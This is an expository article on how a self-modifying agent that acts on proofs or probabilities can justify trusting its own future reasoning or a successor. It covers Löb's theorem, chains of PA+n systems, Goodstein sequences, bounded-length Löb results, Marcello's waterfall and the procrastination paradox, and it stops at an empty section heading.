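# Proof and probability as grounds for an agent's trust in its own reasoning

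## What does it mean for an agent to trust its own reasoning?

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. An agent trusts its own reasoning when it relies on conclusions it has not yet reached. People do this constantly. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives the example of someone who plans a driving route to a new city but not each step, and who counts on working out the rest when the time comes. The assumption that later reasoning will be sound matters more for an agent that can rewrite its own program or design another agent to carry on its work, because an error in that assumption affects everything the new version does.

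In the 1930s, Kurt Gödel found limits on what a formal system can prove about itself. In a 2013 draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff asked what those limits mean for a machine that redesigns itself. Much of the later work comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California.

### Proof, soundness and consistency

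A formal system is a fixed set of axioms and inference rules whose proofs a machine can check. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, or PA, whose axioms describe the counting numbers in terms of zero, the step from each number to the next, addition, multiplication, and induction. Induction is the principle that if a property holds for zero, and holds for the next number whenever it holds for a given number, then it holds for all of them. A proof in PA is a finite list of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule. For example, PA has a short proof of 2 + 2 = 4 that can be checked line by line without any insight.

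PA is about numbers, but it can also express facts about proofs. Gödel gave every formula, and every list of formulas, a code number, so that "this list is a proof of that formula" becomes an arithmetical relation between two numbers. For any statement φ, logicians write □φ for the arithmetical statement that a proof of φ exists. If φ is "2 + 2 = 4", then φ is about a sum, while □φ is about the existence of a number that codes a proof of φ. Most of the problems with self-trust come from the difference between φ and □φ.

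A system is consistent if it never proves a contradiction, and sound if it proves only true statements. Soundness is the stronger condition, since a toy system whose only axiom is "7 is even", with no rules for deriving anything else, is consistent but not sound. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, expresses soundness as a scheme that states, for each formula φ, that if φ is provable, then φ (in symbols, □φ → φ). Consistency is in effect the special case where φ is plainly false, such as 0 = 1. Since 0 is not 1, the statement "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" amounts to the claim that 0 = 1 has no proof.

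### Credence, stakes and two registers

A proof is either valid or invalid, but most reasoning supports its conclusion only to some degree. The usual measure of partial belief is credence, a probability between 0 and 1. Someone who has never looked up the trillionth decimal digit of π might sensibly have credence 0.1 that it is a 7. The digit is fixed, and the person is uncertain only because they have not computed it.

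*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) illustrates logical uncertainty with a ball dropped into a box that has two exits and contains a needlessly complicated Rube Goldberg machine. An observer may be unsure where the ball will come out because she doesn't know which machine is in the box. She may also know exactly how the machine is built and still be unsure, because tracing its workings is too much work. This second case is logical uncertainty, and standard probability theory can't represent it because it assumes a reasoner who knows every logical consequence of her beliefs. An agent that wonders what it will conclude tomorrow is in much the same position, since it may be able to read its own program and still not know the output.

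An agent calculates expected utility by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its credence in that outcome and adding up the results. A bet that either wins 10 or loses 4 has an expected utility of 3 if the agent gives each outcome a credence of 1/2.

An invented problem shows how much the stakes can matter. A machine has two registers (memory cells that each hold a number), and both start at zero. The agent wants them to hold two numbers whose sum is 8 and whose product is 12. It gains 20 if it succeeds, gains nothing if it leaves the registers at zero, and loses 1,000 for any other setting. The agent may write the numbers itself or build another agent to do it.

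The answer, 2 and 6, is easy to compute. Justifying the decision to hand the task to a successor is harder, and the payoffs mean the justification has to be strong. Suppose the agent has credence *p* that its chosen course will succeed, and expects a wrong setting if it fails. Acting is better than leaving the registers alone only if 20*p* − 1,000(1 − *p*) is greater than zero, which requires *p* to exceed 1,000/1,020, or about 0.98. A successor that will probably set the registers correctly can therefore still be worse than no successor.

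### Self-modification as succession

The register problem is about an agent building another agent, but it also models an agent that changes itself. Whether an agent overwrites its own program or writes a new program, starts it and shuts down, the result is a machine running new code. In both cases, the old agent had to use the reasoning it had at the time to decide whether the new code should run. The same description fits the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is worth making.

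Demski and Garrabrant take the comparison further. They write about embedded agents, which are part of the world they act on and made of the same sort of material. To such an agent, its future self is one more piece of the environment, and they see "no deep difference" between building a successor that shares one's goals and keeping one's own goals the same over time. On this view, even ordinary learning is a kind of succession. *Vingean reflection*, an article on Arbital, an online collection of explanations of AI alignment, applies the idea to a single extra minute of thought. A chess player that can reflect on itself would not think for another minute if it expected its further thoughts to aim at losing.

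Demski and Garrabrant acknowledge one difference between the two cases. An agent that constructs a separate agent faces more directly the problem of giving it the right goals. The register problem sets that difficulty aside by fixing the payoffs, so the remaining question is whether the successor will reason its way to the right numbers. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff say that a design "tiles" when each agent approves a successor built on the same principles, and this can continue indefinitely, like repeating tiles across a floor.

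### One proof, all my proofs, all my successor's proofs

Suppose the agent with the registers acts only on what it can prove. It could proceed in several ways, which differ greatly in how much it must take on trust.

An agent can find a proof of φ, the statement that writing 2 and 6 earns 20, check each line, and write the numbers. It relies on its axioms and on having checked this particular proof carefully, but it doesn't need an opinion about proofs in general. Because it has derived φ directly, it can ignore □φ, the statement that φ is provable.

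An agent can also resolve now to act later on whatever proof it finds in the meantime. To justify that policy, it must trust every proof it might find before seeing it. Weaver describes a case where this makes a practical difference. A machine shows by a short argument that a statement φ has a proof, but the proof is too long for any feasible computation to write out. The machine has established □φ and needs φ. Without the soundness schema, or at least its instance for φ, it cannot infer φ from □φ, and is left with the infeasible task of writing out a proof it already knows exists.

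Finally, an agent can build a successor to look for proofs and act on them, but it must then trust every proof the successor might find. In Weaver's version, a machine M builds an assistant M′ that reasons in the same formal system and alerts M when it has proved a statement φ that M could act on. Although M knows exactly how M′ reasons, the alert gives M only □φ, the statement that φ is provable. M's remaining option is to get the proof and check it line by line, so the assistant saves much less work than intended.

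*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), a paper on heuristic arguments in mathematics, defines trust in a way that covers both of the harder cases. One proof system trusts another about φ if it proves the sentence "if the other system proves φ, then φ is true". When an agent trusts its own future proofs, the same system fills both roles. When an agent trusts its successor's proofs, the successor's system may be weaker, stronger or the same.

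Weaver gives a reason to think that an agent can accept each of its proofs as it arrives without accepting the general principle that whatever is provable is true. He uses "proof" in the informal sense of a perfect rational justification. Someone who has established that φ is provable seems entitled to conclude φ. But the general principle covers all proofs at once, including any that rely on the principle itself, so its justification risks being circular. For formal systems, the difficulty is proven. By Löb's theorem, a consistent system at least as strong as PA can prove □φ → φ only when it can already prove φ.

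Trust also has a counterpart for reasoners that use estimates instead of proofs. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* considers a hypothetical program that estimates quantities from heuristic arguments and revises its estimates as it receives new arguments. Suppose the program is given an argument that there exists an argument that some quantity X is large. If it trusts itself, that should be enough to raise its estimate of X, even though nobody has produced the argument that X is large.

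### Expecting good play without knowing the moves

An agent would not need general trust if it could work out beforehand everything its successor would do. In the registers example, it could run through the successor's search, see that the result is 2 and 6, and approve. But then it would have solved the problem itself, so the successor would have added nothing.

Soares and Fallenstein argue that a parent agent that could check its successor's behaviour in every scenario would already know what the successor was going to do, so the successor would be no smarter than the parent. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this the Vingean principle, after the writer Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is for humans to predict how minds smarter than their own will behave. Under this principle, an agent must judge a smarter successor by general reasoning about its design, without predicting its exact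 actions.

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, shows that such judgement is possible. According to Arbital, the programmers decided to run it against Kasparov without knowing which moves it would make or how he would answer them. They knew how it searched the tree of possible moves and replies. This justified their belief that it was trying to win and was going about it effectively, which gave them good reason to run it.

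In formal models, the Vingean principle allows the agent to refer to its successor's actions in its argument only inside quantifiers, expressions such as "every" and "some". The agent with the registers cannot argue that the successor will write 2 and 6, so it has to argue that every action the successor takes will be one the successor has proved to be good, and that every such action is in fact good. The second claim requires the agent to trust all of the successor's proofs. Checking proofs one at a time is therefore not enough for an agent that follows the principle and whose successor acts on proofs.

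The principle also helps explain why researchers began with proofs, even though practical agents face uncertainty. The standard theory of expected utility assumes an agent that knows all logical truths. For such an agent, Demski and Garrabrant observe, knowing that its future self will act rationally is the same as knowing which policy its future self will follow, so the model leaves out the difficulty of trusting something one cannot predict. MIRI's *New report*, the announcement of a 2015 paper by Fallenstein and Soares, defends formal proof on this ground, as the best formal model of abstract reasoning then available, but concedes that real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on proofs.

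### What a proof leaves open, and what a probability leaves open

An agent deciding whether to approve a successor can look for a proof from its own axioms that the successor will do well. Or it can look for evidence and arguments that justify a high credence that the successor will do well.

Soares and Fallenstein point out that people use formal methods when they want extremely high reliability, as in autopilot software. They suggest that an agent might want something similar before a dangerous self-modification, even if the rest of its reasoning is probabilistic. But a proof guarantees its conclusion only if its axioms are true, and the conclusion applies to a physical machine only if the machine has been described accurately. For example, a proof that a program writes 2 and 6 assumes that the registers store what the program sends them. If a memory cell is faulty, the agent loses 1,000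 even though the proof is correct.

A description of a machine can also go wrong by leaving out features that seemed irrelevant. Soares and Fallenstein recount an experiment, published by Bird and Layzell in 2002, in which a genetic algorithm (a search that breeds and selects candidate designs) had to make an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. The algorithm turned tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio, which picked up and amplified signals from nearby computers. This could not have happened on a simulated board with only the features that seemed relevant. Soares and Fallenstein use the experiment to argue that designers need a formal understanding of why a system should work, as well as good behaviour in tests. But the experiment is an equally strong objection to relying on a proof about the simplified board, since even a flawless one would not have accounted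 for the radio.

Some recent work bases an agent's trust on probability or approximation. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, sketch tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility. Earlier results concerned agents that had to prove their actions met some criterion. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), a theoretical preprint on self-improving systems, drops exact self-verification and requires only approximate trust in a successor over a bounded period.

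How reliable a credence is depends on the evidence behind it and the calibration of the reasoner who holds it. A reasoner is well calibrated if, among the claims to which it gives credence 0.9, about nine in ten turn out true. In the registers example, a small calibration error can turn an expected gain into an average loss. An agent with credence 0.99 in its successor computes an expected utility of 9.8 and goes ahead. If successors that it rates at 0.99 succeed only 95 per cent of the time, the average result is a loss of 31.

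An agent that considers many candidate successors and picks the one with the highest estimated value will tend to pick one it has overestimated, even if each estimate is unbiased on its own. Demski and Garrabrant note that Bayesian estimates, which combine each score with prior expectations, remove this predictable error. But these estimates often take too much computation, and they work only if the agent's prior, its initial credences, reflects the world well enough. They doubt that any prior can meet that condition when the search has optimised the candidates to score well under that same prior.

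## Why can a consistent proof system not certify its own proofs?

In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin considered a sentence H that PA proves equivalent to □H, the statement that H has a proof, and asked whether PA proves H. Gödel had used a sentence equivalent to its own *un*provability, and had shown that PA cannot prove it if PA is consistent. In 1955 Martin Löb showed that PA does prove H. His argument established a more general result, Löb's theorem, which states that if PA proves □φ → φ, then PA proves φ. Since PA proves □H → H, it also proves H.

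The theorem holds for every formal system that includes the axioms of PA. Its hypothesis concerns what the system proves, not what people believe about the system. Levine (2026) distinguishes the two in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey of open problems for mathematicians. When we say that PA proves φ, we are speaking from outside PA, and we mean that a finite proof exists. The sentence □φ belongs to arithmetic and can appear as a line in a PA proof.

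### The proof of Löb's theorem

The proof uses a sentence L that PA proves equivalent to "if L is provable, then φ", written □L → φ. Gödel's code numbers let us construct such a sentence for any φ.

L resembles an old puzzle sentence, "If this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists." Suppose the puzzle sentence is true. Then its condition holds, so Santa Claus exists. This shows that if the sentence is true, Santa Claus exists, which is what the sentence states. So the sentence is true, and Santa Claus exists. PA avoids the paradox because no formula of arithmetic defines truth for all arithmetic sentences. Arithmetic can only express provability, and PA cannot in general prove that if φ is provable, then φ. Löb's theorem assumes that PA can prove this for the particular φ in question.

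The proof also needs three facts about □, which logicians call the derivability conditions:

- Necessitation: if PA proves A, then PA proves □A. Checking a given proof is a finite calculation, and PA can reproduce any finite calculation.
- Distribution: PA proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B). Anyone who has a proof of A → B and a proof of A needs only one more step to reach B.
- Inner necessitation: PA proves □A → □□A. This is necessitation as a theorem of PA, where before it was a fact about PA.

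Now suppose that PA proves □φ → φ. Then PA proves each of these lines in turn:

1. L → (□L → φ). This is one half of the equivalence that defines L.
2. □(L → (□L → φ)), by necessitation from line 1.
3. □L → □(□L → φ), by distribution from line 2.
4. □L → (□□L → □φ), by distribution inside line 3.
5. □L → □□L, by inner necessitation.
6. □L → □φ, from lines 4 and 5.
7. □L → φ, from line 6 and the hypothesis □φ → φ.
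8. L, because line 7 is the statement to which L is equivalent.
9. □L, by necessitation from line 8.
10. φ, from lines 7 and 9.

The argument uses the hypothesis only at line 7. Lines 1 to 6 hold for any φ, including false ones, and show only that a proof of L would yield a proof of φ. Without the hypothesis, the argument stops there and does not prove φ itself.

### The second incompleteness theorem

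Let φ be the contradiction 0 = 1, so that □φ → φ expresses the consistency of PA. By Löb's theorem, if PA proves this statement, PA proves 0 = 1. So if PA is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, published in 1931.

Löb's theorem also follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose PA proves □φ → φ, and add "not φ" to PA as a new axiom. The enlarged system proves that PA has no proof of φ, which is equivalent to the enlarged system being consistent. The enlarged system therefore proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent. This means "not φ" contradicts the axioms of PA, so PA proves φ. In this sense, Löb's theorem is the second incompleteness theorem applied to PA plus "not φ" for every statement φ.

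### Accepting proofs without accepting the rule

An agent that reasons in PA can use any proof it has. Once it has proved that 2 + 2 = 4, it can also prove "if 2 + 2 = 4 is provable, then 2 + 2 = 4", because a conditional follows from its conclusion. But this instance of the soundness schema is useless to the agent, which already had the conclusion. Instances for statements it has not yet proved would help, but by Löb's theorem, PA cannot prove the instance for any statement that it never proves. So the agent can accept each proof it finds, but it cannot prove the soundness schema in general.

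None of this is evidence that PA proves anything false. The sentence □φ states that some number codes a proof of φ, but the axioms of PA also hold in "nonstandard" structures that contain extra elements beyond 0, 1, 2 and so on. In some of these structures, an extra element satisfies the formula "codes a proof of 0 = 1", although it corresponds to no list of formulas that anyone could write down. PA proves only what is true in every structure where its axioms hold, so it cannot prove that nothing codes a proof of 0 = 1.

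Writing the missing rule into the axioms does not help, because the resulting system is inconsistent. Suppose the axioms of a system T include those of PA and, for every φ, "if T proves φ, then φ". Then T proves the hypothesis of Löb's theorem for every φ, so it proves every φ, including 0 = 1. Most people who work with PA accept its soundness anyway, and whether they can justify this without a proof is a philosophical question.

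### The parent, the successor and the missing inference

In the registers example, Good(m, n) means that m + n = 8 and m × n = 12. The parent and its proposed successor both reason in a system T that includes PA. The parent takes an action only if it has a T-proof that the action will either leave the registers at zero or put a good pair in them. Building the successor is also an action, so the parent needs such a proof about everything the successor might write.

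The parent reads the successor's code. It finds a procedure that searches for T-proofs, and an instruction that writes m and n only after the search has returned a T-proof of Good(m, n). From this the parent can prove:

*For all m and n, if the successor writes m and n, then □Good(m, n).*

To satisfy its own criterion, it has to prove:

*For all m and n, if the successor writes m and n, then Good(m, n).*

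The inference from one to the other requires "for all m and n, if Good(m, n) is provable, then Good(m, n)". The parent can prove this for 2 and 6 by doing the sum. But the general statement also covers wrong pairs such as 1 and 1. T refutes Good(1, 1), so a T-proof of Good(1, 1) would make T inconsistent. Conversely, an inconsistent T would prove every statement, including Good(1, 1). To rule out the successor writing 1 and 1 because it has proved Good(1, 1), the parent would therefore have to prove that T is consistent. By the second incompleteness theorem, it cannot do so unless T is inconsistent.

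Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle. The parent rejects a successor that has exactly the same standards of proof, even though the parent would have acted on any of the successor's proofs if it had found them itself.

This parent can avoid the problem by building a successor that checks the two numbers, by adding and multiplying them, before writing them. The parent can then prove directly that the successor will write only a good pair, because a short calculation settles whether a pair is good. No such calculation settles a claim about infinitely many cases, such as the claim that a program will never crash on any input. If the goal depends on claims like that, a proof may be the only evidence the successor can obtain, and the parent again needs the missing inference.

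### Why chains of weaker successors run out

The parent can make the missing inference if its successor uses a weaker system. Let T+1 be T plus, for each formula φ(x), the axiom "for every number x, if T proves φ(x), then φ(x)". The added axioms concern proofs in T, not proofs in T+1, so Löb's theorem does not lead to a contradiction. If T is sound, so is T+1. A parent that reasons in T+1 can complete the argument about the registers for a successor that reasons in T.

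Repeating this step gives T+2, whose new axioms assert the soundness of T+1, and so on. An agent that starts with PA+2 can approve a successor with PA+1, which can approve a successor with PA, so the chain allows two handovers. The last agent can still set the registers, but it cannot approve another agent that acts on proofs in PA.

Combining the axioms of T+1, T+2, T+3 and all the rest into one system, T+ω, still does not allow an endless chain of successors. For every number n, T+ω proves the soundness of T+n, but it does not prove its own soundness, so the parent has to choose a particular n for its successor. If it chooses a million, its successor has a million handovers left. Logicians continue the sequence past T+ω with T+(ω+1), T+(ω+2) and far beyond, and they index the systems by ordinals, which extend the counting numbers into the infinite. Each handover moves to a system with a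 smaller ordinal, and every descending sequence of ordinals is finite, so a higher starting point lets the first agent choose a longer chain but never an endless one. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also built systems that avoid this descent, but those systems have other drawbacks.

### What a successor loses at each step

The systems in a finite chain differ considerably in strength. If they were almost equally strong, a long enough chain might be tolerable. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff illustrated this difference in strength with Goodstein sequences, which the English logician Reuben Goodstein studied in 1944.

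The usual kind of Goodstein sequence starts from a number written as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written in the same way. Replacing every 2 by 3 and subtracting 1 gives the next term. That term is written in base 3 in the same way, then replacing every 3 by 4 and subtracting 1 gives the term after it, and so on. Starting from 3, which is 2 + 1, the sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, which is 2², it begins 4, 26, 41, 60, 83 and keeps growing for an enormous time, but it also reaches zero. The number of steps this takes has more than 100 million digits.

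Every Goodstein sequence ends at zero, and the proof again uses ordinals. Each term becomes an ordinal when the base is replaced, wherever it appears, by ω, the first infinite ordinal. Changing the base from 2 to 3 does not affect the ordinal, but subtracting 1 makes it smaller. A sequence that never reached zero would therefore give an infinite descending sequence of ordinals, and none exists. These ordinals are all below ε₀, the limit of ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω), and so on.

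For any given starting number, PA can carry out a version of this argument, because the argument needs only the ordinals up to some fixed height below ε₀. PA can also prove that a recipe produces such a proof for every starting number, so it proves "for every x, PA proves that the sequence from x ends". But Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that PA does not prove "for every x, the sequence from x ends".

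One axiom of PA+1 is "for every x, if PA proves that the sequence from x ends, then it ends". This axiom and the theorem about the recipe together imply the general statement. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wrote in their 2013 draft that they had not checked this. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the post that announced the draft, warned that nobody had reviewed the draft and that it might contain mathematical errors.

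*Some reflections on the relationship between logical incompleteness and concrete incompleteness* (2024) confirms the claim with a result about a slightly broader class of sequences, in which the base may grow by any primitive recursive rule (roughly, one that a program can compute using only loops whose number of repetitions is set before each loop starts). Over PA, the statement that all these sequences end is equivalent to the 1-consistency of PA. A system is 1-consistent if it never proves a false statement of the form "some number has property P", where a calculation can check P for each number. PA can define truth for statements of this form, so the soundness axioms of PA+1 imply that PA is 1-consistent. PA+1 therefore proves that every primitive recursive Goodstein sequence ends, including the usual ones, in which the base grows by 1 at each step.

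The broader version is also closer to Goodstein's own definition, which *Mathematical Incompleteness Results in First-Order Peano Arithmetic* (2021) describes as more general than the one most articles take from Kirby and Paris. The same paper notes that the methods Gerhard Gentzen used to prove PA consistent in the 1930s also establish its 1-consistency. As *Goodstein revisited* (2014) explains, Gentzen assigned an ordinal below ε₀ to every derivation in PA and showed how to turn any derivation of a contradiction into another with a smaller ordinal. A contradiction in PA would therefore start an infinite descent through the ordinals, just as an endless Goodstein sequence would.

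The result depends on the form of the soundness schema. A weaker version of PA+1, which adds "if φ is provable, then φ" only for sentences without the free variable x, does not prove Goodstein's theorem. If PA proves φ, the added axiom is redundant. If PA does not prove φ, the axiom follows from the true statement that no number codes a proof of φ. Adding such true statements to PA does not enlarge the class of functions it can prove computable on every input, and the length of a Goodstein sequence grows faster than any function in that class. The parent with the registers also needs the version with variables, because its claim is about all m and n.

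This loss of proof strength has practical consequences for a chain of agents. Suppose a parent that uses PA+1 hands over to a successor that uses PA, and the successor must decide whether to run a program that computes the Goodstein sequence of any number a user enters. The successor can prove that the program stops for each particular number, but not that it stops for every number, which the parent could have proved in a few lines.

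### Do limits on proof length help?

Any actual machine searches only through proofs of limited length. The formula □ₖφ means that φ has a proof of at most k symbols. For any fixed k, there are only finitely many such proofs, and PA can in principle check them all. If PA is consistent, it therefore proves, for each particular k, that no proof of at most k symbols leads to a contradiction. Löb's theorem does not forbid this limited form of self-trust.

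The certificate must grow with the length of the contradictions it rules out. *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) sets out the known bounds, which go back to work by Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák. A proof that no contradiction of at most n symbols exists needs at least n^ε symbols, for some fixed ε greater than zero and all large n, and a polynomial number of symbols is enough. The lower bound implies the second incompleteness theorem. If PA proved "for every n, no contradiction of at most n symbols exists", anyone could substitute a particular n into that proof. This would lengthen the proof only by roughly the number of digits in n, so for large n it would be far shorter than the lower bound allows.

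A parent that can write proofs of up to k symbols may therefore be able to approve a successor with a smaller limit. Suppose, for illustration, that certifying a successor with limit n takes a proof of n² symbols. A parent with a limit of 10¹⁶ symbols can then approve a successor with a limit of 10⁸, which can approve one with 10⁴, which can approve one with 100. The chain of successors is again finite, this time because the proof limits shrink rather than because the axioms weaken.

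For the chain not to shrink, PA would have to certify the limit n in about n symbols. The lower bound does not rule this out, since n^ε is less than n whenever ε is below 1. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, call this the bounded consistency problem and know of no solution. They do show that a system cannot always certify a failed search within the search's own limit. Their counterexample is a program that looks for a proof, at most k symbols long, that it will output D. It outputs C if it finds one and D if it does not. Such a proof would make the program output C, so its conclusion would be false. A sound system therefore has no such proof, and the program outputs D, but the system cannot prove this within k symbols.

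A parent that wants its successor to have stronger axioms probably needs longer proofs to certify it. *Adversarial Problems and the Limits of Uniform Resolution* (2025) contrasts two cases. A strong theory can certify its own consistency up to a given length with a proof of polynomial size. Doing the same for the next theory up, which adds the consistency of the original as an axiom, is conjectured to require larger proofs. This has not been proved, so short proofs may still exist.

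### Löb's theorem with a length limit

A consistent system can prove, for each limit k separately, that whatever a successor establishes within k symbols is true, but it cannot prove a single rule that covers every k. Critch (2016) showed that the general rule fails for much the same reason as before. In his theorem, φ[k] is a statement that may depend on k. Suppose the system proves that, for every k above some starting point, □ₖφ[k] implies φ[k]. Then for every sufficiently large k, φ[k] has a proof of at most k symbols. If φ[k] is "1 + 1 = 8" for every k, a system that proved the general rule would also prove that 1 + 1 = 8.

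The journal version, *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem* (2019), presents the result as one about formal verification software and theorem provers, which always work with bounded resources. In a blog post, *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, Critch concluded that "infinite computational resources are not to blame for the weirdness".

His main application of the theorem is to the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose the players are programs that can read each other's code, and each cooperates only if it finds a proof, within k symbols, that the other will cooperate. For large enough k, two copies of this program cooperate, even though each one's choice depends on a proof about the other's. If a short enough proof of cooperation exists,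 each copy finds it and cooperates, which makes the conclusion of the proof true. The system can verify this implication, so the bounded theorem supplies the proof when k is large enough. The registers are different because finding a proof that 1 + 1 = 8 would not make it true.

Critch derived his theorem from assumptions about how efficiently a proof system can handle its own proofs. The most demanding was a version of necessitation that limits proof length. If φ has a proof of ℓ symbols, the system must be able to prove that such a proof exists in a number of symbols proportional to ℓ. Duclaux and colleagues removed this assumption for a specific system, PA with two extra symbols for the actions "cooperate" and "defect". They proved a weaker bound, a polynomial of degree 16 in ℓ, and showed that it is enough because the argument applies necessitation only to proofs whose length is at most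 a power of the logarithm of k. Even the sixteenth power of such a length is far below k when k is large enough.

The proof is written in Lean, a programming language whose kernel checks every step of a proof. Language models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of code, about 96,000 of which went into this one bound. Because the kernel checks each proof, readers don't have to trust the models, but they do have to trust that the human authors correctly defined the system and the length of a proof.

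No explicit value is known for "sufficiently large k". A degree-16 bound allows about 10³² symbols, before any constant factors, to verify a proof of 100 symbols, though the number actually needed may be much lower. Levine lists as an open problem how long the shortest proof of φ can be, given a proof of □φ → φ with k symbols. He also asks for an explicit limit above which two of the proof-seeking programs cooperate. He suggests starting with a weak system and a pair of simple programs, and tabulating by computer the smallest limit at which they cooperate.

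## Can an agent that acts only on proofs trust a successor as strong as itself?

If each agent's system is its successor's system plus soundness axioms, the chain of successors must end, because the ordinals that index such systems cannot descend forever. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 draft describes two designs without this limit. In Marcello's waterfall, named after Herreshoff, each successor has weaker axioms than its parent, but the sequence never ends. In parametric polymorphism, which was Benja Fallenstein's idea at MIRI, every agent has the same axioms, and a parent discounts each of its successor's proofs by one step. Neither design gives an agent the full soundness schema for its own system, so neither contradicts Löb's theorem.

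### A descent with no bottom

The waterfall is an infinite list of systems, W₀, W₁, W₂ and so on, each of which proves that the next is sound. The systems' axioms use a property ψ that PA can prove for each number separately but not for all numbers at once. A suitable ψ(n) is "n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC", where ZFC is the standard axiom system for set theory. If ZFC is consistent, PA can prove ψ(n) for any given n, since this only requires checking the formulas that n codes. But if PA proved that ψ holds for all n, then ZFC, which proves everything PA proves about numbers, would prove its own consistency.

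The system Wₙ has the axioms of PA and, for each formula φ(x), this axiom:

*If ψ(n), then for every x, if Wₙ₊₁ proves φ(x), then φ(x).*

Since Wₙ proves ψ(n), it can prove unconditionally that Wₙ₊₁ is sound. An agent that reasons in W₀ can therefore approve a successor that reasons in W₁, which can approve one that reasons in W₂, and so on without end.

The argument that the systems are consistent depends on the condition ψ(n). Suppose ZFC contains a contradiction, and k is the smallest number that codes one. Then ψ(k) is false, so the extra axioms of Wₖ add nothing and Wₖ amounts to PA. The system before it amounts to PA+1, the one before that to PA+2, and W₀ to PA+k. This is an ordinary finite chain of sound systems. ZFC can carry out this reasoning, so it proves that if such a k exists, W₀ is consistent. If W₀ were inconsistent, ZFC could verify the contradiction and prove that no such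 k exists. ZFC would then have proved its own consistency, which it cannot do if it is consistent. So if ZFC is consistent, W₀ is too, and the same argument works for every Wₙ.

The waterfall also preserves much more strength than a finite chain. Each system proves that the next is sound, and the next one contains PA, so each system contains PA+1. The next one therefore contains PA+1 too, so each system contains PA+2, and so on. Every agent in the waterfall stays strong enough to prove that every Goodstein sequence ends. Each successor is still strictly weaker than its parent, since the parent can prove that the successor's system is consistent and the successor cannot prove this itself.

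The waterfall's systems are consistent but unsound, as Fallenstein (2013) pointed out in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*. With the choice of ψ above, every one of them proves that ZFC is inconsistent.

To see why, let D be the statement that every Wₙ proves the inconsistency of ZFC, and suppose that PA proves D. Each Wₙ includes PA, so it also proves D, and in particular it proves that Wₙ₊₁ proves ZFC inconsistent. The argument inside Wₙ now has two cases. If ZFC is inconsistent, we are done. If ZFC is consistent, then ψ(n) holds, so Wₙ₊₁ is sound and its theorem that ZFC is inconsistent is true. Every Wₙ therefore proves that ZFC is inconsistent, so D holds. PA can carry out this argument, so it proves □D → D, and by Löb's theorem it proves D.

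A different choice of ψ would not help. Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Procrastination Paradox*, reports a theorem of Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong. If every system in an infinite series extends PA and proves the next one sound, then the systems' axioms are never all true of the ordinary counting numbers and hold only in nonstandard structures.

An unsound system can still be reliable about some questions. Suppose Wₙ proves that no agent in the chain will ever write a wrong pair to the registers. If that were false, some agent would write a wrong pair at some step, and Wₙ could prove this by running the programs up to that step. Wₙ would then prove a contradiction, which is impossible because it is consistent. So the waterfall's agents can be right about what will never happen even when they are wrong about what will eventually happen.

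### The button nobody presses

The procrastination paradox turns this kind of error into a failure to act. An endless sequence of agents, numbered from 0, must make sure that someone presses a button at least once. It does not matter when. Each agent can press the button or leave it to the next. It leaves the button if it finds a proof, within a generous time limit, that a later agent will press, and otherwise it presses. Agent n reasons in Wₙ, so agent 0 can argue as follows:

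1. Agent 1 will either press the button or leave it, and it will leave it only if it has found a proof in W₁ that a later agent will press.
2. If agent 1 presses, someone after me has pressed.
3. If agent 1 leaves the button, W₁ proves that a later agent will press. Since W₁ is sound, a later agent will press.
4. So whether or not I press, agent 1 or an agent after it will press.

Agent 0 therefore does not press the button. Agent 1 can make the same argument about agent 2, and so can every later agent about its successor, so no agent ever presses it.

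The example also shows why the theorem that Yudkowsky reports is true. W₀ proves that some agent will press the button, but for any particular agent, it can also prove, by tracing the program, that this agent does not press. These results are consistent, but both are true only in a structure where the agent that presses has a nonstandard number, which no real agent has. The argument needs only that each system proves the next one sound.

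For the waterfall, it is more accurate to blame the axioms than step 4. Step 4 follows from the assumption that W₁ is sound, which W₀ proves, but W₁ is not sound. A comment on the forum post *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* instead calls the step invalid, because the reasoning supplies an inductive step without a base case. The comment also observes that the paradox needs an endless sequence of successors. If the universe is finite, or the first agent sets a deadline, the last agent has no successor to leave the task to, so it presses the button.

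This makes some people doubt that the paradox matters, since no real machine will have infinitely many successors. The usual reply is that a person in the same infinite situation would see immediately that the way to get the button pressed is to press it, so a formal model that misses this leaves out something about ordinary reasoning. Another option is to accept the paradox and restrict the goals. "Press the button by step 100" causes no difficulty, because if the agents fail, they fail at a definite step, whereas there is no such step for "press the button eventually". Likewise, waterfall agents can safely pass on the goal "never write a wrong pair", but if they aim to write 2 and 6 eventually, the registers may stay at zero forever.

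### Trusting a successor's consistency

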